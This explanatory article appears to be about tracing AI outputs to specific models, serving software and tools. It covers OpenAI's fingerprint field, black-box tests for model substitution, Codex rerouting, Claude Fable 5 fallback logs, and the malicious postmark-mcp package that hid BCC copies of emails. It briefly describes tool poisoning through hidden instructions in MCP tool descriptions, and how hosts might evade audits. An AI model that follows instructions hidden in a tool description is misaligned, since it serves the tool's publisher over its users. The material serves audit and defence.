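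A hash of a model's weights would identify the model more precisely than a name, because even a tiny change to the weights would change the hash. Anyone can compute one for a model with public weights, but only the provider can do so for a closed model, and the customer would have to trust the result. In an example from Anthropic, its 2025 interface for looking up a model returned the model's ID, display name, creation date and type, but no hash. A hash would have stayed the same through all six of the problems described here, so it is useful mainly for ruling out a change of weights.

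Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. On the same page, it warns that the router, safety filters and code that picks tokens can change, and that such a change is the most likely explanation if a stable model starts to behave differently. So "configuration" evidently covers less than a customer might assume. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* had made a similar promise, describing snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms". That can be true of the weights, but in August 2025 a Sonnet 4 request was far more likely to reach a wrong server on Anthropic's own platform than on Google's.

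Fixing a bug can also change a model's behaviour. Anthropic warned that its corrected token-picking code might include or exclude slightly different tokens, and that a few customers might want to adjust their sampling settings. An identifier for the serving software would therefore need to change when the provider fixes a bug as well as when it introduces one.

### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI has offered something close to a serving-software identifier. Responses from its Chat Completions interface can include a system_fingerprint, a short code for "the backend configuration that the model runs with", according to OpenAI's *Chat* reference page. Developers can use it with a "seed", a number meant to make the system repeat the same random choices each time. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that even then the answers may differ, and recommends watching the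 fingerprint for backend changes.

A customer can't tell from the code whether a new fingerprint means different chips, software or weights, and can't work out any of the eight details in the table from it. OpenAI makes the field optional and marks it as deprecated, which usually means that developers should stop relying on it. The response contains one other useful field, the service tier, which may differ from the tier the customer asked for, so a log should copy the value from the response.

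In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, an old post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that four calls to one model name returned one fingerprint three times and another once, and concludes that the field is of little use for tracking updates to a model. That may be right, but an investigator would have wanted this variation in August 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic had attached one code to answers from the correct servers and another to answers from the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers in the worst hour, 840 would have had the first code and 160 the second. If users complained about 10 of the 840 and 30 of the 160, the complaint rates would be about 1% and 19%, and the cause would be fairly easy to narrow down. Without the codes, Anthropic would have seen only that complaints had risen to 4%.

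A provider could do this without disclosing how its systems work, by keeping a private list of what each code means and showing it to an investigator after an incident. The provider would have to keep the list at least as long as customers keep their logs. If the field is deprecated and no such list exists, a customer who wants to know whether the software behind a model name has changed has to test the model's behaviour.

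### Testing a model from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a way to check whether a company that hosts an open model is really running the published version. The hosts' interfaces return only text, so the method compares the text with answers from a trusted copy of the model:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the host, using the same settings.
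3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which the two have the same token or character.
4. Average these counts for pairs from the trusted copy (A), pairs from the host (B) and mixed pairs (C), and calculate A + B − 2C.
5. Work out how large this figure gets by chance, by comparing the trusted copy with itself 1,000 times. Flag the host if its figure is larger than 95% of those.

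If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the figure close to zero. If two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the host at 20, and mixed pairs at 10, the figure is 12 + 20 − (2 × 10) = 12. A host whose answers were unusually repetitive could produce this pattern.

In simulations, the method detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then used a stricter threshold to test 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. They treated both 16-bit and 32-bit copies as legitimate, so a service failed only if it differed from both. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as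 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team disclosed this and published its code and data, so others can check the result.

### Honest differences between hosts

The newest work, from October 2026, suggests that the older test works less well on subtler alterations, such as a host answering 10% of requests with a cheaper model and the rest with the right one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had already considered this kind of evasion, and also recommended test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a host can't recognise them and treat them differently. Honest hosts also differ from each other, which complicates testing. They choose different levels of randomness, penalise repetition to different degrees and sometimes add their own system prompts, usually without telling anyone.

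*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for these differences. Its method runs each of the host's answers through a trusted copy of the claimed model and measures how unlikely the answer is compared with what that model would normally write. It then adjusts one randomness setting for the whole batch, which absorbs most of the differences between honest hosts because those affect every answer. An answer from another model tends to remain unusually unlikely after the adjustment. The method counts these outliers and flags the host if there are more than honest configurations of the model usually produce.

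Mei and colleagues tested it on 26 ordinary services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They also adjusted two older tests, including a version of Gao and colleagues' method, to tolerate the same legitimate differences. Neither detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. However, Mei and colleagues made these adjustments themselves, and a team has less reason to get the best out of a rival method.

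The table shows how often *API-TAIL* detected that a host was answering 10% of 200 requests with something other than Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model of the same generation | 83% | 99% |
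| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% |

The two rows for Qwen3.6-27B show the same model on two platforms. With long answers, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time on one platform and never on the other, so the software around a model can affect the test more than the model itself does. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the 69% rate to 93%, but the other rate stayed at 0%. These misses matter because replacing a model with its previous release is one of the changes an investigator would most want to notice.

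The test also flags things that are not substitutions. It flagged one host, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list of honest configurations, the test flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time, because the developer applies such a penalty. But services that had compressed the weights to 4-bit precision passed when the answers were short.

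### Watching a closed model for changes

Both methods as described so far need a trusted copy of the model, which nobody outside Anthropic has for Claude. Outsiders can instead compare a closed model's answers with earlier answers from the same service, as Gao and colleagues suggest.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They set the randomness to zero and look for prompts to which the model still gives more than one first word, which happens when two tokens are almost tied for the top spot. Even a tiny change to the weights or the software can break the tie, after which the model keeps giving the same word. They found such prompts on 78% of the 131 services they tried. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 services, they detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry showing that Together AI had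 pointed the name of one Mistral model at an entirely different model. The cause of most of the others remains unconfirmed.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), monitored 189 services hourly for over four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are "pervasive". It relied on token probabilities, which only some services return, and had no independent record of when changes happened.

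Both kinds of monitoring would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in its early weeks. Chauvin and colleagues sent about 15 requests a day to each service and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the chance that at least one of the 15 would reach a wrong server is about 11%. A monitor that always sets the randomness to zero could also miss a fault that affects only ordinary requests, because a provider may handle the zero setting with special code, as Anthropic's December 2024 patch did.

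### What the tests can't identify

A positive result shows that a service's answers differ from a reference, but not which of the eight details changed or whether the company intended the change. A compressed model, a new system prompt, a compiler fault and a deliberate switch to another model can all produce the same result.

The tests also provide little evidence about any particular answer. *API-TAIL* scores answers one by one, but it allows between five and eight outliers in 200 before it flags a service, because services running the model they claim to run produce a few too. If the refund company ran its saved answers through the test and found that the fallback model's payment request was an outlier, that would justify a closer look, but it would not be evidence that a different model wrote the request. A test run in October shows how the service behaves in October, and can reveal something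 about August only if somebody saved enough answers in August.

To identify what produced a single past answer, an investigator needs a record the provider made at the time. In principle, the provider could attach a mathematical proof that it ran a particular model. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model, which is far too slow for a language model. *API-TAIL* cites newer methods that check a provider's computation with less computing and allow for small numerical differences between machines, but these also need the provider's cooperation.

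## Requests answered by another model: Codex rerouting and Claude fallback

Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 was accidental, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately sent some requests to a different model from the one the customer had chosen. Each company had released a model so capable at hacking that the company wanted extra safeguards, so it had a less capable model answer requests that looked risky. To trace such an answer, an investigator needs to know which model the customer requested, which model responded and why the switch happened. Customers didn't always receive all of this information, and it is easy to misread.

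### GPT-5.3-Codex and a line in the log

OpenAI published *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report on a new programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the model was the first the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a level at which its rules require additional safeguards. These included classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories. When the classifiers flagged traffic as high-risk, OpenAI sent it to GPT-5.2 instead.

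A week after the launch, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, posted *Ask HN: GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on the technology forum Hacker News. The subscriber wrote that Codex had worked normally since the morning, then became much slower and felt different. After turning on detailed logging, the subscriber found that the event marking the end of a response had "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in its model field.

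That field was good evidence, and its dated snapshot identified the responding model quite precisely. The change in speed was much weaker evidence. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model. Someone with that experience might have expected a switch to an older model to make Codex faster.

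The field doesn't include a reason for the switch, and the subscriber saw it only after turning on logging. A difference between the requested and returned model names doesn't prove that a provider rerouted the request. A customer who requests an alias may get back the name of the snapshot behind it, so a logger that flags every mismatch would raise too many false alarms. To avoid them, it needs a list of each alias's snapshots.

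OpenAI had given some notice of rerouting. *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that people doing cybersecurity work "may be impacted" by the classifiers, which is too vague to make anyone expect a different model. *Cyber Safety* explicitly describes rerouting to GPT-5.2 and explains that API request logs show which model responded. When OpenAI wrote that page, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about rerouting, and OpenAI expected to add the message to its other programs within days. A forum user quoted what seems to be an earlier text, in which OpenAI was still planning the messages. A user in early February could therefore have read that rerouting happened, but would have had to open a log to find out whether it had affected a particular request.

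The reason for a reroute could also lie outside the session, because OpenAI was checking accounts rather than individual requests. It planned to move to checking requests "in most cases". If a developer tested a login page for weaknesses on Monday, GPT-5.2 might answer their question about a button's colour on Tuesday, and even a complete trace of Tuesday's session would not explain the switch. OpenAI let affected users regain access by verifying their identity, but the subscriber on Hacker News reported that the problem came back after verification.

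OpenAI seems to have treated API customers differently from Codex users. According to the text in the forum thread, OpenAI might temporarily revoke access to the model and return an error with the code "cyber_policy" if suspicious activity passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers newer models such as GPT-6 Cyber, also describes temporary access limits and notes that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. An error is easier to trace than a reroute because nobody can mistake it for an answer from the requested model. The customer's orchestrator may then call another model, as the refund company's did after the timeout, but the customer controls that step and can log it.

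### The safeguard that Fable 5's users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but more safeguards. A hash of the weights would therefore be the same for both models, even though Fable 5 performs much worse on hacking tasks.

Most of the new safeguards were visible from the start. If a classifier in Anthropic's apps flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered it and the user saw a notice. API customers got a refusal with a reason, unless they had chosen to let another model answer.

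Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed from the system card. It said the safeguard covered work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's example methods were prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives; steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction; and a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights.

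Anthropic disclosed the policy in its 319-page system card, but a user whose request triggered the safeguard got a weakened answer with no notice, refusal or switch to another model. Only requests involving frontier model development were handled this way. The same passage lists the safeguards against distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) among the visible ones. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but those organisations had no way to tell that they were affected.

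A customer's log could not have shown this. The model field would presumably have contained Fable 5's name, which would have been correct because no other model had answered. The change was in the prompt or in the model's calculations, which only Anthropic could see. The black-box tests described earlier would have needed an unrestricted copy for comparison, which in practice meant Mythos 5.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, however frustrating, but treats the hidden one as the damaging part. On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard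 visible. In a further statement, quoted by Willison (2026), it promised that flagged requests would start falling back to Opus 4.8 that week, with a notice each time, and that the API would return a reason.

Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. This is reasonable, because an attacker who learns which requests the classifier flagged can reword them until one passes. But hiding the safeguard harmed honest customers. A research team whose training code ran badly would have looked for the mistake in its own instructions, or concluded that the model was weak at such work. Anthropic could have kept a private log of the affected requests and confirmed them to an investigator later, without revealing anything to an attacker at the time.

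The revised system card, with a changelog dated 11 June, describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and explains that fallback replaced it, but doesn't give the hour of the change. Someone investigating a poor answer from that week would need to know which version was in force, and would need Willison's copy of the old wording to find out what the first version did.

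### What Anthropic's response records

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, in its version of 24 November 2026, describes the current format. When a classifier blocks a request, the customer receives a refusal by default. The refusal is an ordinary successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors won't detect it. The customer can also ask Anthropic to retry blocked requests on another model, either by naming up to three models or by choosing "default", which lets Anthropic choose.

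Suppose the restaurant-equipment company asks Fable 5 to check its refund page for security holes. A classifier blocks the request before Fable 5 writes anything, and Opus 4.8 answers. The table shows a shortened version of the record.

| Field | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level `model` | claude-opus-4-8 | The model that produced the returned answer |
| `fallback` block: `from` | claude-fable-5 | The model that declined |
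| `fallback` block: `to` | claude-opus-4-8 | The model that took over |
| `fallback` block: `trigger` | refusal, cyber | Why the switch happened |
| `usage.iterations`: entry 1 | message, claude-fable-5, 0 output tokens | The blocked attempt |
| `usage.iterations`: entry 2 | fallback_message, claude-opus-4-8, 264 output tokens | The attempt that answered |

In the fallback block, the "to" field always contains the full ID of the model that took over. If the requested model was the one that declined, the "from" field repeats the name the customer sent, which may be an alias.

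The "default" setting also behaves rather like an alias. Anthropic picks the fallback model according to the type of refusal, doesn't publish the choices for each model, and can change its recommendations. Customers therefore can't tell from their settings which model answered.

The record also leaves out some settings. A customer can set a separate answer length limit, thinking settings and speed for each fallback attempt. The entries in Anthropic's example contain the model and its token counts but not these settings, so a logger has to copy them from the request.

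This kind of fallback happens only when a safety classifier blocks a request. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the customer gets an error. The refund company's switch to a fallback model after thirty seconds would leave no fallback block, because its own orchestrator made the switch. A customer's own retry after a refusal leaves no fallback block either. The refusal and the answer are then separate responses, and the customer's software has to record that the answer replaced the refusal.

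### Three ways to log the wrong model

A simple logger might keep the requested model's name, read the first event of a streamed answer (one that arrives piece by piece), or look for a fallback block and assume that the requested model answered if there is none. The table shows which model each method would record for streamed answers when the customer requests Fable 5 and has set Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

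| What happened | Requested name | First streamed event | Fallback block | Actual author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| Block before any output | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Block partway through the answer | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |
| Later turn sent straight to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |

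Recording only the requested model's name gives the wrong answer whenever a fallback happens. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn Anthropic's customers about this in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. How often this happens depends on the work. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and command-line tasks, a classifier blocked Fable 5 in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the work in those trials. Anthropic's system card discloses this next to Fable 5's score of 84.3%, and copying the score without that note credits Fable 5 alone with the work of two models.

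Reading the first streamed event identifies the model that answered if the block comes before any output, because Anthropic waits for the fallback model to start before sending the event. If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic has already sent the event with Fable 5's name in it. A developer who tests the logger with an obviously forbidden request would probably see only the first case and conclude that the logger works.

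If Fable 5 is blocked partway through a streamed response, Opus 4.8 receives the text written so far and continues from it, so an error in the first paragraph may be Fable 5's and an error in the last may follow from that one. If the response isn't streamed, Anthropic discards the partial text and Opus 4.8 starts again without seeing it. The list of attempts contains Fable 5's output tokens in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator has to check whether any of Fable 5's text appears before the fallback block. The logger therefore has to preserve the order of the response's blocks.

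**Looking for a fallback block** fails on later turns because of what Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic sends the conversation's turns straight to the model that answered, to avoid paying for attempts that a classifier would predictably block again. These turns have no fallback block because no model declined them. Instead, they have a "fallback_message" entry for Opus 4.8 in the list of attempts, no entry for Fable 5, and Opus 4.8's name in the top-level field.

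Suppose the company asks its security question at 10:00 and at 10:10 asks the same assistant to change the colour of a button. Opus 4.8 would probably answer both, but only the 10:00 record would contain the reason for the switch. By 11:30 the routing may have expired, and Fable 5 could answer again. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed even within the hour, so the log needs a conversation number to connect the turns and the name of the model that answered each one.

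Bricken and colleagues recommend using the list of attempts, which is the most reliable field, but a logger can misread that too. If every model in the chain declines, the last one still appears as a "fallback_message" even though the customer received only a refusal, so the logger has to check how the response ended. If the fallback model is too busy to run, the refusal may include a recommended model to try, but that model has not run.

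One model name can't describe a whole session when its agents use different models. Bricken and colleagues report that when a classifier blocks a sub-agent's request in Claude Code, only that sub-agent moves to Opus 4.8, while the others stay on Fable 5. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested and the responding model, which would help if software filled in both for every call.

The format has changed since the launch. In June the fallback block had no "trigger" field, and a streamed answer had no block at all if the classifier acted before any output. An investigator therefore can't conclude from a missing reason in a June record that Anthropic had no reason.

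### How Inspect records the same event

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, records the model that answered in its main model field, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. It also adds a fallback record with the requested model, the responding model and the number of requests that fell back, and keeps Anthropic's list of attempts and the chain of handoffs. When sticky routing sends a turn straight to the second model, Inspect creates the same record with an empty chain, so a reader can tell whether a classifier blocked that turn or an earlier one.

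This avoids all three errors. However, "ModelOutput.model" contains the model that answered, while the "model" field in the fallback record contains the one the customer requested. Someone who exports both to a spreadsheet under the heading "model" would mix them up.

UK AISI's example program for finding fallbacks has a similar problem. For every fallback, it reports that the requested model "refused this request". That would be false on a sticky turn, because the requested model never received the request. Checking for an empty chain of handoffs would fix this.

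If no fallback model answers, Inspect by default scores the refusal like any other output. The score is typically zero, and UK AISI notes that it looks the same as a real failure at the task. Testers can separate the two by setting Inspect to report refusals as errors. Otherwise, some of the weaknesses they report in a model may be refusals caused by its classifiers.

In November, UK AISI's page and Anthropic's differed on whether Anthropic's API reports why a request was switched to another model. According to UK AISI, the API does not report the refusal category when a fallback model answers. Anthropic documents a "trigger" field that contains the category, though it can be empty if the refusal fits no named category. UK AISI probably wrote its statement before Anthropic added the field. The statement also describes the blocked attempt as unbilled, but the costs section further down UK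 AISI's page says Anthropic bills for some categories, so the page seems to combine older and newer text.

Anthropic's page is the better guide to its own API, but anyone who relies on Inspect's logs should check whether the logs include the category, and save Anthropic's original responses until that is clear.

### Did the classifier and the declining model matter?

The classifier passes all three rough tests from the refund case. It acted on the request, and it had the authority to stop Fable 5's answer. A plausible replacement, such as a more precise classifier, might have let the request through, since Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work sometimes triggers these blocks. An investigator should therefore list the classifier as material, even if the final answer was good.

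However, Anthropic's record identifies the classifier only by category, such as "cyber", and not by version. Anthropic said at the launch that it would keep improving the classifiers. If the company's security question went to the fallback model in June and Fable 5 answered it in October, the two records would show different responding models but not the classifier change that caused the difference. The classifier needs a stable identifier as much as the model does, perhaps a code like OpenAI's system fingerprint.

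Whether the declining model was material depends on when the block came. If Fable 5 had written nothing, it is in much the same position as the refund company's usual model, which timed out. If it had streamed half an answer before the block, it wrote part of the answer and was clearly material. If Anthropic discarded a partial answer, none of Fable 5's words reached the customer, but they may have triggered the classifier.

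The customer's choice of Fable 5 can affect the response even if Fable 5 wrote none of it. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, so the requested model helps determine which requests a classifier blocks and which model takes over. In the Codex case, GPT-5.3-Codex may never have received the rerouted requests. If so, a log that kept only the requested model's name would lead readers to attribute the answer to a model that played no part in writing it.

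Customers can't easily run the change test here. If they resend a blocked request to Fable 5, it will usually be blocked again, so they can't see what Fable 5 would have written. Partners with access to Mythos 5 can come closer to running the test, because that model has the same weights as Fable 5 without the relevant safeguards.

Anthropic's benchmark scores allow a rough estimate of the average effect of fallback. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, 3.7 points more than Fable 5. If the whole gap came from the 20.9% of trials that fell back, the switch lowered the score in those trials by about 18 points on average. Across the whole test, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points. The blocked tasks may have been ones where the stronger model had a bigger advantage, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when it took over another model's unfinished work. Some of the gap could also be chance,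 since each task had only a handful of attempts.

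## The postmark-mcp package: a tool that changed while keeping its name

The list of material contributors in the refund case omitted the payment tool, on the assumption that it worked as its name implied. That assumption failed for an email tool called postmark-mcp in September 2025, when a new release began sending hidden copies of outgoing messages to an outside address. The tool's name, inputs and returned results stayed the same.

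### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Postmark-mcp used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to other software. An MCP server offers tools, and a client in the agent's software calls them. Some servers run on the user's machine from a downloaded package, and others run remotely on the publisher's computers.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the exchange:

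1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts.
3. The client shows this list to the model.
4. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs.
5. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server.
6. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

The model therefore chooses a tool by reading text that the publisher wrote, and never sees the code.

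### The releases of September 2025

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It had an official MCP server on GitHub, but later said it had not published the server on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. Someone unconnected to the company copied the official code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Koi found versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 harmless. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an outside address in the "Bcc" field of emails, so that address received a copy the other recipients could not see.

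Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first release to 15 September. The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, and Snyk gives the same date for 1.0.18, the last release it lists. Koi's report appeared on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Koi contacted the publisher and got no reply. The publisher deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept running.

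According to Snyk's dates, the publisher released the 15 versions within about two days, so few users can have tested them for long. Koi and Postmark both stress that the publisher earned trust over those versions, which makes the deception sound longer than Snyk's dates suggest.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave an estimate of about 300 organisations sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives about 1,643 downloads in total, which is compatible with Koi's weekly figure because the package was on npm for only about ten days. Some of the downloads were probably of harmless versions.

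Koi wrote that the package copied every email, which seems slightly too broad. In the 1.0.18 code that Snyk published, the sendEmail tool has the extra line, but sendEmailWithTemplate, the other tool for sending email, doesn't.

### What a log could establish

Suppose an agent sent one email with release 1.0.15 and another the next day with 1.0.18, and its orchestrator labelled both calls "send_email". The table shows what five kinds of log would contain. The hashes are invented, and the server's reported version under 1.0.15 is inferred from Snyk's finding that the extra line was the only notable difference between the two releases.

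| What the log records | Email sent with 1.0.15 | Email sent with 1.0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and outcome | send_email: success | send_email: success |
| Version reported by the server | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 |
| Release installed from npm | 1.0.15 | 1.0.18 |
| Hash of the package | 3b7e | c91a |
| Hash of the tool description | 58d0 | 58d0 |

With only the first row, an investigator could establish that the agent asked to send an email and that the software reported no error, but couldn't establish which package handled the request or who else received the message. Even a log of the full result would have looked normal, because the tool returned the message ID, the recipient and the subject, but not the hidden copy.

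Logging the version that the server reports would have been worse than logging no version. Snyk's copy of the malicious release was 1.0.18 on npm and 1.0.14 in its package file, but it reported itself to clients as 1.0.0. Someone who searched those logs for 1.0.16 or later would have found no matches and might have concluded that the company was safe.

The npm release number distinguishes the two emails if the log takes it from the installer's own record, but it may not identify all the code that ran. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, and seven responded differently although their versions were fixed. Three of the seven changed after a reinstall of the same versions. One possible cause is visible in postmark-mcp's package file, which listed its dependencies as version ranges such as "^4.0.5". A range lets npm install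 a later compatible release, so two machines with the same version of postmark-mcp could have run different dependency code.

A hash of the package would identify which copy ran even when the version numbers disagree, but only if there is a known hash to compare it with. After the deletion, nobody could download the package from npm to compute one. The security company ReversingLabs still listed a SHA-256 hash for release 1.0.18 in its record, *postmark-mcp*. A company that had installed 1.0.16 would have needed a listing for that release or its own saved copy. The package's hash also doesn't cover the other packages it depends on, so the log has to include their hashes as well.

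The description hash probably didn't change, because the publisher altered the code and left the text that the model read. The hash would not have revealed this attack, but it would have helped to rule out tool poisoning, in which the publisher hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. In that kind of attack, the description hash might change while the code stays the same. The package hash helps to establish what the tool did, and the description hash helps to explain why the model called it. In release 1.0.18, sendEmail had no general description, only a short text for each input, so the hash has to cover the inputs too. The logging project Assay (2026) attaches such a hash to each recorded decision, and warns that it doesn't make the tool safe or show what its code does.

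An investigator who has the release number or the package hash can get a clear answer from the change test. Replacing 1.0.18 with 1.0.15 would have prevented the hidden copy, so the tool was material to the leak. The tool did not influence the email's content, so to explain that, the investigator would look at the model and its instructions.

### Why tool names are weak identifiers

Under the MCP specification, a tool's name should be unique within its own server, but it can match the name of a tool on another server. Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and "send_email" would be an obvious choice for any email server. The specification recommends prefixing the tool's name with a server identifier, but advises against using the server's own name, because two servers can have the same name.

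Servers should now include their name and version in every result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the protocol doesn't verify either, and they are meant for display, logging and debugging. An honest publisher can get them wrong by forgetting to update a line of code. A reliable identifier has to come from the client, for example a label in the company's own configuration together with the package's name, release and hash.

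Package names have the same weakness. "Postmark-mcp" referred to both Postmark's own project on GitHub and a stranger's package on npm, and the author line in the stranger's code apparently named the developer of the official project. In 2026, another package, mcp-server-postgres, imitated an official server by leaving the publisher's prefix out of its name, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. During installation, it sent details of the user's computer elsewhere.

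A remote tool can change without a release because the publisher only has to edit the code on its own computers, and the customer has no package to hash. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed something, such as a description, while keeping the same identifiers. For 370 of them (4.2%), the remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name.

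Most of these changes may well be harmless, since a publisher might have switched hosting companies or corrected a description. But Kraishan could count only the changes that publishers had entered in the registry, so the census would not include code altered behind an unchanged address. It would also not include changes in what the tools do, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records contained tool definitions.

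Remote tools also stop working. In a sample that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed for twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. An investigator trying to replay a run from three months ago may find that one of its tools is no longer available.

A tool's description can change after someone approves the tool and before a model uses it. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and says servers that support change notices "should" send one to subscribed clients. Sending a notice to a client doesn't guarantee that a person hears about the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, found that clients did not alert users when a definition changed.

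The list can also depend on the user's permissions, and a client may store a copy for a while (five minutes in the specification's example). An investigator who requests the list after an incident could therefore receive text that the model never read. To avoid this, the client has to hash the definition it showed the model, both at approval and at each call. It should also save the text, since nobody can recover a description from its hash.

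Customers can test a tool's behaviour instead, much as they can test a hosted model. In the ProbeID method, they record a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs, later send it a random selection of the same inputs, and compare the answers. In one experiment with tampered tools, this cut the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9 out of 16. The agents' success rate was the same with or without the check, so the harm could not be detected from that rate.

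However, the method would probably have passed postmark-mcp. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that it can't detect a side effect that doesn't appear in the tool's response, and the hidden copy didn't appear there.

### What the protocol and its registry provide

In the specification of 28 July 2026, a tool's definition has a name, an optional title, a description, icons, its inputs and outputs, and notes on its behaviour. It has no field for a version or a hash. The specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit, but leaves the contents of the log to them.

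The same version removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a log can't use session numbers to connect calls. Request numbers aren't reliable for this either, because they have to be unique only among requests still waiting for an answer. The trace number is the better link, and the specification reserves a place for it in each call.

The official MCP Registry is a separate service that lists publicly available servers. It opened as a preview on 8 September 2025, a week before postmark-mcp appeared on npm, and its documentation still called it a preview in October 2026, according to the legal-software company Vaquill. The registry describes servers and points to their packages, while the code stays on npm or elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* and *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* describe most of the safeguards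 in the table.

| Safeguard | What exists now | Effect in a case like postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | A server's name begins with a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved it controls | Would show that the publisher wasn't Postmark, but not that a release had changed |
| Versions | Each publication needs its own version number, and nobody can edit the entry afterwards | Would distinguish the releases, but npm would still hold the code |
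| File hashes | Required for one package format, MCPB, and checked by clients before installation | None, because the registry's npm example has no hash |
| Signed tool definitions | Proposals only | Uncertain |

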